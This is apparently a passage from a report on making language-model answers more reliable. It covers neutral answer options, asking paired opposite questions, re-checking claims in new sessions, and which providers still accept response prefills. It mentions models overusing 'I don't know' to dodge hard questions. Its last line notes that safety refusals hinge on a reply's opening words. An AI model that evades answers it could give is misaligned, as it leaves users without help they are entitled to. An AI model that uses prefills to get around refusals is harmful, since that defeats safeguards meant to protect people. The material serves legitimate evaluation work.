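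**Questions should allow "it depends" and "I don't know" as separate answers.** *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* cites survey research in which people used a middle option both for moderate agreement and for indecision, so a single "maybe" is hard to interpret. It also cites a study in which a middle option helped on topics where many people are neutral but made answers less valid on polarising ones. These findings concern people, and language models may use the options differently. A model can also overuse them instead of answering hard questions, so developers should count how often it declines to answer as well as how often it is right.

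**Ask the question in opposite forms.** If a model says "No" to both "Is 391 prime?" and "Is 391 composite?", the program can withhold its answer. If each answer is right with probability $p$ and the errors are independent, the answers on which both forms agree are right with probability

$$\frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}.$$

With $p = 0.8$, agreed answers are right about 94% of the time, but the two forms agree on only 68% of the questions. The real gain will usually be smaller, because a model that has learned something false tends to give the same wrong answer in both forms. *Rehearse* (2026), which uses model graders to predict which changes to an experiment will work, applies a similar rule by presenting each pair of options in both orders and accepting only matching verdicts. This reduced the variation between runs from 5.1 to 1.7 points, but it doubled the number of calls and left some pairs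 without a verdict.

Using opposite forms of a question also helps with graders that reason, but it doesn't replace the reasoning. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that graders generally became less consistent when the prompt told them to give a verdict without an explanation.

**Checking the claim in a new session** works best for a specific claim, such as whether 17 is a factor of 391. The snowballing study showed that models can often reject their own false claims this way. The new prompt should leave out the earlier verdict, because including it can make a model more confident in that answer. Each claim needs another call, and someone has to choose which claims to check. Testers should include some claims they know to be true, to catch a checker that rejects everything.

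Only developers can **train the model to retract wrong answers**. Training on text that contains corrections greatly increased how often one small model fixed its mistakes, but self-correction can also make models abandon right answers. A program that reads only the first word will miss the retraction, so the software also has to read the whole reply.

### Which models still accept prefills?

Some providers have stopped accepting prefills, which testers use to study commitment. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended them for skipping preambles and enforcing formats, though an older Anthropic page limited them to replies without extended thinking.

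Anthropic stopped accepting prefills with Claude 4.6. *Model Migration Guide*, apparently a copy of its instructions to developers, states that Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 return an error when a request contains one. It mostly recommends a setting for structured output instead. *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable* (2026), a user's complaint on a Google developer forum, quotes the error message, which states that the conversation must end with a user message. Later Claude models don't accept prefills either, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from the software company Agno.

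For other companies, the best evidence comes from arithmetic tests in 2026 by Baherwani and colleagues, who could not prefill OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 but apparently could prefill Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5. Later models from the same companies may differ. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can prefill it, because they control all the text that goes into it.

Testers should also check what their software does when a model doesn't accept prefills. Agno's software, for example, adds a user message after the prefilled text, so the request succeeds but the model starts a new reply instead of continuing the old one. Models abandon an inserted answer more readily in a new turn, so a tester who misses the change could wrongly conclude that the model is better at retracting answers.

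Safety refusals also depend heavily on a reply's opening words, so a provider's policy on prefills matters for more than accuracy.
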